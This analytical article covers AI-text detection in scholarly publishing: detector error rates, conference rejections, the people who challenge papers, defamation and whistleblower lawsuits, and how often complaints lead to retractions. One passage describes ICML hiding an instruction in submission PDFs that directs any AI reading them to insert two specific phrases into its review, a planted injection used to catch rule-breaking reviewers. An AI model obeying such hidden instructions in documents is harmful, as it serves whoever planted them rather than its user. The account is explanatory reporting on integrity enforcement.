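Second-language writing doesn't always have low perplexity. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays in Czech by non-native speakers were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports Turnitin's statement that its detector had a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only on texts under 300 words.

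The old finding therefore does not discredit every current detector. The near-zero error rates of the best commercial tools are encouraging, but none of the tests in the table focuses on non-native writers. Non-native writers also have more reason than others to ask a chatbot to polish or translate their work, which exposes them to a different kind of false accusation.

### Why a flag can be wrong half the time

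Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few of the papers it checks are AI-written. Suppose a publisher runs 10,000 papers through a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If 10% of the papers are AI-written, it correctly flags 900 of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human papers, so 91% of the flags are right. If only 1% are AI-written, it correctly flags 90 papers and wrongly flags 99, so more than half of the accused authors would be innocent.

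The general rule uses odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (catch rate ÷ false positive rate)

Here the detector multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 1 = 90. Odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99, a probability of 48%. The starting odds are hard to know. The first section's estimates for whole pools of papers range from 7% to 17%, but they include polished text.

A second piece of evidence can change the result a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of AI-written papers cite a work that does not exist, compared with 0.5% of human-written ones. Such a reference would then appear in 18 of the 90 correctly flagged papers and, on average, about 0.5 of the 99 wrongly flagged ones. A paper with both a flag and a fabricated reference would be AI-written about 97% of the time. But requiring both would miss the other 72 correctly flagged papers.

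This works only if the second piece of evidence does not go wrong for the same reason as the first. A second detector may add much less. Suppose it also catches 90% of AI text but repeats half of the first one's false positives, perhaps because both react to the same formal style. Both would flag 81 AI-written papers and about 50 human ones, so only 62% of the joint accusations would be right. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles and found that they agreed on 88%. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the agreement doesn't show how often both were wrong.

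With a false positive rate of one in 10,000, the same calculation gives 90 correct flags and about one wrong one. The best detectors have largely overcome the base-rate problem for prose written and edited without AI, but many honest authors now use a chatbot to improve their English.

### Polished or generated?

Most rules allow an AI to improve the wording of a person's ideas but not to supply the ideas. A detector analyzes only the final text, which doesn't show who supplied the ideas. When a chatbot rewrites a person's sentence, it chooses many of the words, so the result can look just like a sentence it came up with itself.

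Saha and colleagues tested detectors on peer reviews that AI had only polished. Some conferences let reviewers use AI for polishing but not for writing. To imitate reviewers who follow that rule, the team asked models to improve the grammar and flow of human-written reviews while keeping the content. They discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. Pangram still labelled 3.1% of these reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%, even though both tools also have a "mixed" label. The rate depended on the polishing model, and for Pangram it ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

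In another invented example, 100 of 10,000 reviews are generated and 4,000 are written by humans but polished with AI. At a rate of 3.1%, Pangram would wrongly flag about 124 of the polished reviews, more than the number of generated reviews. Saha and colleagues conclude that organisers cannot currently enforce rules that allow only polishing.

Careless polishing makes a review more likely to be labelled "AI". If the reviewer also uploads the paper, or does not tell the model to preserve the content, the model may add points of its own. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". In another test, a person supplied the main points and a model expanded them to about four times the length. Pangram labelled 93% of these reviews "AI", although the judgements came from a human. Saha and colleagues therefore think Pangram's estimate that 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated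 is probably too high.

Karr and colleagues found a much higher rate of flags than Saha and colleagues did. When Gemini rewrote human abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, without limiting it to corrections. This goes well beyond proofreading, so their conclusion that detectors flag acceptable editing depends on whether one accepts that much rewriting. Together, the two studies suggest that text is more likely to be flagged the more words the AI replaces. Saha and colleagues also found that edits like those of the grammar checker Grammarly did not cause the problem.

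A complete ban on AI would remove the need to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses, but it would still be hard to enforce. Pangram labelled 75% of the AI-polished reviews "human", so most people who broke the ban by polishing their reviews would go undetected.

### What gatekeepers accept as evidence

Plagiarism software can show the passage an author copied, so both sides can compare the two texts. An AI detector gives only a score, without a source, which leaves the accused with nothing to check, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* points out. Science Editor's *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* notes that journal editors struggle to establish AI use because detection software is often not reliable enough. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's summary, the COPE forum's advice is to act in proportion to the evidence and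 to consider involving the author's institution only if there are signs of research misconduct.

Two large machine-learning conferences have nevertheless rejected papers over AI use in 2026, on different kinds of evidence. ICML's organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, rather than using AI-text detectors (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The instruction told any AI that read it to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

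The organisers found 795 such reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked each one. They then rejected 497 papers submitted by those reviewers. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. The method catches only reviewers who give the PDF to a chatbot and paste in its answer, and it needs no help from the chatbot's maker. But it depends on the conference supplying the document that the reviewer gives to the AI, so a journal cannot use it to check a finished manuscript it receives.

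NeurIPS (2026) used the AI detector Pangram to check submissions to its position paper track, which allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers divided each paper into passages of about 100 words and calculated the share that Pangram flagged. They rejected 77 papers because the share was at least 90%. They also rejected 79 papers with a share of at least 80% and further grounds for suspicion, such as a co-author with another rejected submission, and 22 with a share of at least 50% and no declaration of AI use. They asked 123 more author teams, whose papers scored between 80% and 90%, to prove that they had complied.

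NeurIPS tested the method on 159 papers that another conference had published in 2022, before ChatGPT. None had half or more of its passages flagged. The organisers also had GPT-5.5 edit ten short passages in various ways, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted edits. Ten passages are too few to rule out the 3% error rate that Saha and colleagues measured.

Testing a whole paper protects against that error better than testing a single passage. If 3% of polished passages are falsely flagged, a paper with 20 passages will have fewer than one false flag on average, and it is very unlikely to have ten. Saha and colleagues accept this argument, but only if the errors are independent. An author whose natural style resembles a chatbot's might be flagged throughout the paper.

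The authors who could appeal had to supply an online version history showing the paper before and after the AI edits, and an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. NeurIPS expects such records to become a normal requirement. Karr and colleagues similarly recommend that universities consider drafts, revision histories, declared AI use and the author's own explanation of the work, with the detector result as one input at most. An outside challenger can see only the declaration, and has to persuade an editor or employer to ask for the rest.

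### Will better detectors expose today's papers?

Published papers stay available, so a future detector could examine everything that journals accept now. Such checks have already begun. Karr and colleagues ran 2026 tools on abstracts from 2023–25, and Pangram flagged 15% of them and GPTZero flagged 9%. NeurIPS ran Pangram on 536 position papers from its 2025 conference, and the tool flagged every passage in 8% of them.

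Detectors can also be expected to improve on old papers in particular, because classifiers do worse on text from models missing from their training data. Saha and colleagues trained a classifier on the writing style of reviews, leaving out those by Meta's Llama 3.1. It caught only 45% of the Llama reviews generated from basic prompts, compared with 99% when its training covered every model in the test. A paper written with a new chatbot may therefore escape detection at first and become easier to catch once developers have trained their software on that chatbot's output.

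Better software can't recover information that the text doesn't contain. A heavily reworded paper may have lost most traces of AI use, and software can't find a watermark that the model never added. It also can't show whether the author supplied the ideas or whether the journal required a declaration at the time. Future detectors will also be hard to test. Researchers can be sure that papers from before 2020 contain no chatbot prose, but they have no equally certain sample of human writing from 2025, and human style may have changed in between.

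The other evidence will also weaken with time. An editor who receives a high detector score for a ten-year-old paper will need drafts, version histories or chat logs to confirm it, and the author may have lost them. The editor will still be able to check for fabricated references and examine any data the author posted publicly.

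## Who can raise a challenge, and what do they gain or risk?

A fabricated reference or a high detector score has no effect until someone takes it to an editor, employer or funder who has to respond. Anyone who can read a paper can raise a challenge, but challengers differ in what they hope to gain, what evidence they can get and how an angry author could retaliate. Most of the cases that show this involve fabricated data, duplicated images or manipulated citations, and only a few involve AI.

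### Whom a journal must answer

COPE asks its member journals to have a clear process for handling allegations and to take them seriously however they arrive. Editors should judge an anonymous complaint by its evidence. A stranger who sends an editor a list of nonexistent references therefore deserves as careful a reply as a professor in the field would.

But little happens to a journal that ignores the claim. A complainant who has exhausted the journal's complaints procedure can go to COPE, which looks at whether the journal handled the matter properly but does not rule on the paper. *Scientific sleuthing* (Grove, 2026) reports that Reese Richardson, who worked on the study of PLOS ONE's editors, thinks COPE "lacks teeth". Sholto David, a sleuth who works in a laboratory at an Oxford biotech firm, criticises it more harshly. He describes circular email chains in which the journal waits for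 the author, the author says the university is investigating, and the university waits for the publisher.

When someone comments on PubPeer, the site alerts the authors, who may reply or not. Nobody else has to do anything until someone forwards the comment to a journal or university.

### What a university must investigate

In the United States, a federal regulation called Part 93 covers misconduct in research that the Public Health Service funds, mostly through the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees it. *The PubPeer conundrum* (Caron, Lye and colleagues, 2024) describes how a university must handle an allegation. The university's research integrity officer first checks that the allegation would be misconduct if true, concerns work with this funding, and is credible and specific enough for someone to look for evidence. If so, the university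 must open an inquiry, in which it secures the records, usually appoints a faculty committee, and writes a report. If the inquiry finds that the allegation may have substance, the university must then carry out a full investigation and interview everyone with relevant information.

Universities regard the initial test for an allegation as a very low bar, and it does not depend on who complained. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) accepts anonymous allegations and often writes to universities, telling them to review comments on PubPeer. But a university cannot interview anonymous complainants or tell them whether it will investigate.

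Under the regulation, a university need not examine work more than six years old unless the researcher has since reused it, for example by citing it. Most universities have counted any later citation by the same researcher as reuse. Harvard's policy has a similar limit. In 2021, Harvard received allegations against the business professor Francesca Gino that included papers from 2012, 2014 and 2015. According to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, Gino's lawyers say that Harvard's integrity officer treated those papers as timely because Gino had cited them more recently.

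ORI published a revised rule in September 2024, and universities have had to apply it since January 2026. It narrows the exception to the six-year limit, so a later citation counts only if it concerns the part of the work under suspicion. Caron and colleagues had predicted that such a change, if universities adopted it widely, would put many more allegations past the limit. The limit has not yet mattered for chatbot-written papers, because the earliest will not be six years old until late 2028. After that, a better detector may expose papers that universities no longer have to investigate.

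### Is undisclosed AI use misconduct?

Part 93 defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and the revised rule keeps that definition. Failing to disclose AI use is not on the list, so whether undisclosed use counts as misconduct depends on what the AI produced.

An author who has a model invent measurements and reports them as real has committed fabrication, just as if they had made up the numbers themselves. Using a model to reverse the result in a published western blot is falsification. Generated prose is harder to classify, because plagiarism means using another person's ideas or words without credit, and a chatbot is not a person, although it may reproduce a passage that a real author wrote. Fabricated references are a borderline case, because an invented source is not obviously "data or results". A university must also show that the author acted at least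 recklessly, and a committee could reasonably decide either way about someone who pasted in a chatbot's bibliography and never opened the sources.

Funders can set stricter terms for applications. In July 2025 the NIH announced that it would not treat proposals substantially developed by AI as the applicants' own ideas, and that it might refer cases to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) if it discovered them after making an award. ORI must still apply its existing definition of research misconduct to those cases.

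A challenger who can show only that a paper contains undisclosed AI prose will usually do better with the journal, which can enforce its own disclosure rule without finding misconduct. Some journals do enforce their rules. In May 2026 Retraction Watch listed a report by researchers who said a journal had halted their astrophysics paper after three rounds of review because they had not disclosed that an AI had carried out the work.

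### Seven kinds of challenger

| Challenger | Motive | Standing | Evidence available | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer sleuths | Curiosity, and anger at bad research | Journals should consider the complaint; universities must, if it meets the legal test | The published paper and anything else public | Lawsuits, insults, unpaid hours |
| Scholars named in false citations | Protecting their own name | The same as any reader's | Certain knowledge that they did not write the cited work | Little except lost time |
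| Co-authors and laboratory staff | Conscience, their own reputation, sometimes a reward | The same, but they also count as witnesses | Raw data, drafts, messages, perhaps chat logs | Their job, their references and their own papers |
| Rival researchers | Competition, and the credibility of their field | The same as any reader's | Expert knowledge and failed attempts to repeat the work | Lawsuits, and accusations of envy |
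| Journalists | A story | None, though editors often answer press inquiries | Interviews, documents and tips | Legal threats |
| Funders | Protecting their money | Strong, through the terms of the grant | Applications and progress reports; they can ask for data | Embarrassment about what they funded |
| Companies that sell detection tools | Publicity and sales | The same as any reader's, until a gatekeeper hires them | Scans of thousands of papers | Their reputation, if they are wrong |

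The people with the best evidence often have the most to lose. A co-author or laboratory technician may have drafts and version histories that outsiders cannot see, but the co-author would lose a publication if the paper were retracted, and the technician may depend on the accused for a job. Insiders also cannot easily use PubPeer, which requires comments to rest on publicly verifiable information and acknowledges in its guidelines that this makes the site a poor fit for whistleblowers. Anyone who relies on personal knowledge must use a signed account.

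Sleuths work only from the published paper. Mu Yang, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, spends up to 30 hours a week looking for manipulated images, often just by enlarging them. Yang told Grove that the work was more fun than any true-crime documentary. Yang's reports have led to more than 300 retractions since 2022. In one case, the same graph had appeared in 72 papers, each presented as a different study.

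Peers in the same field have a more personal interest. Solal Pirelli, a software engineer in Lausanne who investigates conference papers, told Retraction Watch that he doesn't care about bad papers in journals nobody reads. He does care when his own publisher puts them out, because he worries about his credibility "if there's a clown show next door".

Scholars named in invented references can immediately prove that the references are false, but they have little reason to take the matter further. GPTZero found a paper whose bibliography credited Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, known for a standard method of training neural networks, with somebody else's work on predicting clicks. Such an error annoys the scholars but hardly harms them, so most would probably do no more than email the editor.

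Funders have the strongest position because they can withhold money or ask for it back. In May 2026, Retraction Watch collected reports of a court order for a historian to repay grant money over a "pattern of plagiarism" and a new rule from a national funding agency in India that applicants must disclose their retractions. ORI had also announced a 15-year debarment for a former Rice University scientist. But funders seldom read the published papers closely, so they usually need another challenger to alert them.

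### When the accused author sues

The best-known lawsuit against sleuths began with Data Colada, a research-methods blog run by three business-school professors, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons. In July 2021 they told Harvard Business School that they believed Francesca Gino, who studied dishonesty, had manipulated data in several studies. Gino denies it. The allegations did not involve AI. The school investigated, found that she had committed misconduct and put her on unpaid leave. In August 2023 she sued Harvard, the school's dean and the bloggers for $25 million, according to Ethier's *Francesca Gino Tells Court Harvard ‘Tries To Completely Sidestep’ The Central Question* (2026).

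In September 2024 Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims against all the defendants after ruling that Gino was a public figure. He also rejected the claim that Harvard and the bloggers had conspired to defame her, according to Poets&Quants' *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard, Data Colada* (2024). Gino later dropped the bloggers from the case, but they had been defendants for more than a year, and a judge decided that she did not have to pay their legal expenses (Byrne, 2025, *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*).

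The suit also hurt Gino. In March 2024 the court made most of Harvard's investigation report public because the report had become part of the court record. In May 2025 Harvard revoked her tenure, the first time it had done so to any professor since formalising its tenure rules eight decades earlier. It then countersued her for defamation, alleging that she had given investigators a falsified dataset, which she denies.

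On 2 November 2026 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims, so they will not go to trial unless he changes his mind. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, reports Joun's finding that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis". Joun found only hearsay support for Gino's allegation that the dean had made a secret deal with the bloggers. He stressed that he had not decided whether Gino committed misconduct. In late November she asked him to reconsider his ruling on her claim that Harvard broke her contract, arguing that he had applied the wrong standard. That request and Harvard's own suit are still pending.

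Gino could fight for three years partly because Bill Ackman, a hedge-fund manager who believes she is innocent, has helped pay for it. Few sleuths have a backer like that. David Sanders of Purdue University also won when the cancer researcher Carlo Croce sued him for libel over his criticism of images in Croce's papers. Grove reports that Croce had to retract numerous papers and lost his post as head of department, although his university found that his lapses in running his laboratory did not amount to misconduct.

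Pirelli at first lost a defamation case over a January 2023 blog post, in which he described signs of citation manipulation in the proceedings of conferences held under the auspices of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Shadi Aljawarneh, a computer scientist at the Jordan University of Science and Technology, had chaired most of the conferences, and some papers cited him more than 100 times each. Pirelli had reported the problems to ACM three months earlier and published the post when he heard nothing back. Aljawarneh filed a complaint, and a court in Lausanne convicted Pirelli on 20 June 2025, as Horizons' *Whistleblower convicted of defamation* reported.

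An appeals court overturned Pirelli's conviction in January 2026 and released its full reasoning on 1 May. Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs* reports that after the conviction, in October 2025, ACM wrote to Pirelli that it had found "clear and convincing evidence" of repeated violations by Aljawarneh. ACM retracted 38 papers. The appeals court accepted this as confirmation of what Pirelli had written and ordered Aljawarneh to pay Pirelli's legal expenses of about 27,000 Swiss francs (roughly $35,000). Aljawarneh had 30 days to appeal to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court.

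Pirelli had to show in court that his accusations were justified. His best evidence was the result of an investigation that ACM finished three years after his first report and four months after his conviction. A slow gatekeeper can therefore harm a challenger as well as leave a bad paper in print, because a challenger who has gone public may need the gatekeeper's findings in court.

Journalists who report such disputes face some of the same pressure. Aljawarneh submitted Retraction Watch's article about the case as evidence for his claim, and after the conviction his lawyers demanded that the site remove it. Retraction Watch left the article up and did not reply.

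The Lausanne court had objected that Pirelli alleged fraud instead of only criticising the quality of the work. PubPeer tries to protect its users from that objection by forbidding allegations of misconduct, and its moderators ask themselves whether they could defend the truth of a comment in court. A challenger who suspects undisclosed AI use is therefore much safer writing "Reference 14 does not exist", which is easy to prove, than "A chatbot wrote this paper". The second claim would be very hard to prove from a detector score, and if the paper's author had declared no AI use, it would also accuse the author of lying.

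### When the government pays the challenger

Almost all sleuths are unpaid, but US law offers one route to a large reward. The False Claims Act lets a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf over a false claim for federal money. Willett (2026), a federal appeals court opinion in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, describes the procedure. The relator files the suit in secret, and the government has 60 days, which a court may extend, to investigate and decide whether to take it over. If the government declines, the relator may continue alone. Defendants who lose can owe three times the government's damages plus penalties, and the relator can receive up to 30% of the money recovered.

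In April 2024 David filed such a suit against the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. He had recently written a blog post about duplicated images in 57 papers by its senior scientists, and he pointed out that the scientists had used the papers in grant applications. That link to federal money allowed him to bring a legal claim over the images.

Dana-Farber agreed in December 2025 to pay $15 million to settle fraud allegations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, the institute admitted that researchers had used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 publications with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. It also admitted that another researcher had won four grants after submitting applications that discussed an article without disclosing that it had similar problems. The institute did not admit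 fraud, and no court ruled on whether it was liable.

David received $2,625,000, or 17.5% of the settlement. He has written more than 6,000 comments on PubPeer, so the award works out to less than $440 a comment before fees and taxes, and nobody had promised him any of it. He told Grove that he didn't start for the money, and that "many things fell into place" for him to qualify as an outsider. Insiders have received larger awards. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle a suit by Joseph Thomas, who had worked in one of its laboratories, over falsified data in grant-funded research. Constantine Cannon, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, puts his award at almost $34 million.

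Awards like these are exceptional in research. Relators received over $330 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Chou, McElroy and McGuinness (2026), but that figure covers all federal spending. Neither the Dana-Farber case nor the Duke case was about AI. An author who used federal money to publish AI-invented data could in principle face the same kind of suit. Undeclared AI prose in an otherwise honest paper would be a much weaker basis for one, because a relator would have to show that the concealment mattered to the government's decision to pay.

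Relators' right to sue is itself being challenged in court. In 2024 a Florida judge ruled their suits unconstitutional on the grounds that relators use government power without having been properly appointed. On 1 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling in *Zafirov*, a case about alleged Medicare fraud. It reasoned that relators are not government officers who need a presidential appointment, because their role ends with the case and brings at most one payment.

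The decision rejects only one of three objections to whistleblower suits. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the court sent the other two back to the Florida judge. Both concern whether Congress may let private people exercise powers that the Constitution gives to the president. Every appeals court that has ruled on such challenges has rejected them, but three Supreme Court justices have signalled interest in the question. Two judges on the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, have also questioned the law.

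The relator also depends on the government's willingness to let the suit continue. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran some of the trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, and sued over the scientific integrity of the trials. The government at first declined to take part, but later stepped in to end the suit, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. On 13 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of both the suit and her separate claim that Ventavia had retaliated against her. An insider can therefore complete the whole procedure and receive neither a reward nor compensation.

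### A company that sells the test

Companies that make detection software advertise their product by exposing bad papers, so they don't need a government reward. In January 2026 GPTZero announced that it had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed 100 invented or garbled references. Its report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, or about 1.1% of those scanned. The report also invites readers to try the company's reference checker.

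Some errors are beyond dispute. One reference listed "John Doe and Jane Smith" as authors, and two gave the author as "Firstname Lastname". Others are less clear-cut, since the company also counted references that listed the wrong co-authors for real papers. Its software flags anything it cannot find online, and Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that this produces false alarms, so an employee checked each flagged reference by hand. One paper's authors replied that they had made a mistake in generating a reference and supplied the correct one, which had a different title and almost entirely different authors.

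GPTZero stood to gain from finding many errors, but a later audit suggests that it did not exaggerate. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, ran their own free checker on papers from four conferences. They counted only references to works that did not exist or references with substantially wrong author lists, and ignored slips such as a wrong year. Roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers had at least two references that were probably invented. That is more than four times the share GPTZero found, even though GPTZero counted papers with just one such error. GPTZero published only cases that a person had confirmed, whereas Russinovich and colleagues report likely ones, so the true figure may lie in between.

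The NeurIPS board did little about the findings. It told Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that incorrect references did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. For example, it said, an author might have given a chatbot a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. The board's statement announced no retractions or corrections, although GPTZero noted that the conference's policy treats invented references as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, interpreted the statement as a sign that the board did not know what to do. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track make authors responsible for verifying their citations.

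The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, were much stricter. During final checks they used software to flag suspicious references and had senior organisers confirm each one. They then rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, regardless of whether a person or an AI had invented the references. They found the problem themselves before publishing the proceedings. But the NeurIPS board learned of its problem from an outside company after authors had presented their papers, when acting would have meant withdrawing published work.

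GPTZero gained a client by exposing invented references, whether or not anyone corrected the papers. A few weeks before the NeurIPS scan, it had reported 50 of them in papers under review for ICLR 2026, and ICLR then hired it to check future submissions, according to Goldman. The prospect of new business also favours scans of famous conferences over obscure journals, where fewer potential customers would notice the results.

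### The complaint about mass allegations

Universities object to the number of challenges. Caron and colleagues argue that allegations from PubPeer have overwhelmed integrity offices and threaten to divert resources from other research integrity work. Three of the four work at a law firm and draw on its experience of misconduct proceedings, so they see the problem mainly from the institutions' side. PubPeer received about 3,500 comments a month in 2022. In a sample of comments from 2019 and 2020, 85.6% were anonymous, and 25 users wrote 17.1% of them.

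Caron and colleagues point out that Part 93 dates from a time when complainants normally knew the research and could answer questions. Now an officer may receive an anonymous email with a link to a comment that two images "look unexpectedly similar", though Western blots often look alike. Under the rule as it stood in 2024, the officer usually had to open an inquiry even when a quick look at the original data would probably have shown an honest mistake. The accused researcher could face months of stress and, if the paper was decades old, might have no data left to show.

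Software makes the imbalance worse. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents a paper on one of their scans, so anyone could scan 100,000 papers for about $4,000. If one in twenty had invented references, that would produce 5,000 complaints. Even at ten minutes each, checking them would take one person more than 800 hours, and a university inquiry takes far longer.

Sleuths reply that they turned to public comments because private ones didn't work. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik reported 2,500 papers to journals, which often did not respond. She then posted many of those papers on PubPeer, along with 3,500 others. Sanders says that science's own methods of correcting itself have proved inadequate, and asks how the critics of sleuths would check the literature instead. David admits that it may irritate him to see people whose papers contain manipulated images hold senior posts while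 he does dull laboratory work. But he thinks his feelings are irrelevant, because a claim in a paper is either true or not.

Brandon Stell, a co-founder of PubPeer, says that the site's critics can rarely name anyone whose career it has unjustly harmed, and that the criticisms posted there have proved accurate in every high-profile case he knows of. This evidence is limited because high-profile cases are the ones that ended in a finding, and researchers whom a university quietly cleared have little reason to publicise the accusation. Stell also does not address the universities' main complaint, that allegations take time to deal with whether they are weak or sound.

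A complaint is more persuasive with some kinds of evidence than with others. An integrity officer can confirm within minutes that a reference doesn't exist, even if the person who reported it is anonymous, envious or trying to sell software. Only the author's drafts or raw data can settle a complaint based on detector scores or similar-looking images. PubPeer's moderators usually reject comments based on automatic image-analysis tools because, in their experience, commenters almost never interpret the output correctly.

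Caron and colleagues want officers to have more freedom to ask the author for the original data first and to close weak cases early, particularly when the allegation is anonymous. They acknowledge that this would work only where the integrity office is well funded and staff can question senior professors without fear of retaliation. Elsewhere, officers might use the freedom to dismiss allegations that deserved a closer look.

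## How often do challenges to published papers succeed?

Universities' complaints about mass allegations would carry more weight if most of the allegations came to nothing. Two ratios bear on this, and they are easy to confuse. One is the share of retractions that followed a complaint, and the other is the share of complaints that led to a retraction. Suppose people complain about 1,000 of a publisher's papers in a year, and the publisher retracts 50 papers, 40 of them after a complaint. Complaints came before 80% of the retractions, yet only 4% of the complaints led to one. In general:

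share of complaints that succeed = share of retractions that followed a complaint × (retractions ÷ complaints)

Publishers announce their retractions but rarely count the complaints they receive, so outsiders usually can't calculate the second ratio from the first. Nearly all the evidence on either ratio concerns fabricated data and reused images, and there is much less on AI authorship.

### Retractions that followed a complaint

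Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist who blogs as deevybee (2026), measured the first ratio in *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*. The Problematic Paper Screener lists over 134,000 retracted papers and links them to PubPeer comments. Bishop took the 800 with at least 100 citations that publishers retracted between 2021 and 2025. She read the comments on each, because people often post on PubPeer only to record a retraction that has already happened. She expected 10–20% of the papers to have a comment from before the retraction, but 58% did.

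Ten commenters with stable names or pseudonyms were each the first to comment on 9 to 50 of the papers, and together they accounted for 27% of the sample. Their real share may be larger, since some people use a new pseudonym for every post.

The 58% is the share of withdrawals that came after a comment, whether or not the comment caused them. A journal may already have been investigating, or the commenter may also have written to the editor. Heavily cited papers have more readers who might spot a problem, so the share is probably lower for ordinary papers. The threshold also excludes most of the paper-mill articles that publishers retract in bulk.

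The figure is even less useful for estimating a commenter's chance of success. It corresponds to about 464 papers. If PubPeer had comments on 5,000 heavily cited papers, roughly 9% of those would have been withdrawn, and if it had comments on 20,000, about 2% would have been.

### Complaints that led to a retraction

To measure the second ratio, someone has to list complaints and follow every one. Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland of the University of Auckland and Alison Avenell of the University of Aberdeen did this with their own complaints about Yoshihiro Sato and Jun Iwamoto, two Japanese doctors who published research on osteoporosis. Sato admitted fabricating data, but Iwamoto's university concluded that Iwamoto had taken no part in the fabrication. Both practised gift authorship, listing people as authors who had not earned it.

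Between March 2013 and February 2020, the three reported 292 of the pair's papers to 77 journals, using a checklist of concerns such as ethical approval, authorship, copied text and impossible data. By October 2020, the journals had retracted 94 of the papers, published expressions of concern about 18 and corrected three. The median time from a complaint to the journal's first action was 22.1 months. In Retraction Watch's *‘The notices are utterly unhelpful’* (2021), the three said that only a quarter of the papers had received a notice within a year. They were surprised that journals did not speed up after Sato's fabrication became public.

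Grey, Avenell and Bolland (2023), in *Ten years later*, followed the same papers to April 2023. By then journals had retracted 113 of the 292 (39%), and another 15 had an expression of concern or a correction. The other 164 had no notice. A 39% retraction rate is low for complaints backed by a confession, since few complainants will have a stronger case, though some of the papers may be sound.

The result depended heavily on the journal. *Neurology* retracted all eight of the papers reported to it, and *Stroke* all seven. The *Journal of Orthopaedic Science* took no action on 20 papers, and the *Journal of the Neurological Sciences* took none on 11. The papers were not all of the same kind, but they came from the same research group and were reported by the same people.

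The way the three complained may also have mattered. They reported 166 papers individually, with specific concerns about each, and in February 2020 they reported the remaining 126 in one email to the journals and publishers. The email drew few responses and very few retractions, so nearly all the 113 retractions must have come from the first group, well over half of which were retracted. But the individual reports had up to seven more years to take effect, and the three may have started with the worst papers. Even so, the comparison is discouraging for anyone who plans to scan thousands of papers for invented references and email the results to publishers.

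An Elsevier employee at the journal *Bone*, which had published 16 of the papers, told the three that the publisher investigated only when it received specific, documented allegations about identified papers. Other publishers behaved similarly. Among 32 journals that had published at least two of the papers, none checked the others on its own initiative after the first complaint, though one asked the three for their opinion of its remaining papers.

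In July 2019 the same researchers sent concerns about 172 clinical trials to 20 publishers and 65 journals, according to slides by Grey, *Publishers’ responses to integrity concerns are inadequate*. The trials all came from the research group of Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher in Iran, and the concerns included unethical conduct and irregular data. Five years later, publishers had not retracted most of the trials, and 888 systematic reviews had cited them, according to slides by Avenell, Grey and Bolland, *Correcting academic publications. Why is it so difficult?* Systematic reviews combine the results of many studies and often guide medical treatment.

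In the latest count, reported in The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers*, journals had retracted 23 of the 172 trials, published expressions of concern about 38, and issued some other kind of editorial notice for 41. The remaining 70 had no notice. Some publishers invented milder labels, such as Springer Nature's "editors notes" and Thieme's "notes of concern". Grey points out that neither appeared in PubMed, where most doctors would look.

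Even a successful complaint may do little to help readers. Avenell, Bolland, Grey and their colleague Hugo Studd compared citations of the trials and found little evidence that any notice, including a retraction, changed how often researchers cited them. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, when citations of papers like these were near their peak. Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, doubts that results from one author's papers apply to papers by others.

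### Does it help to complain in public?

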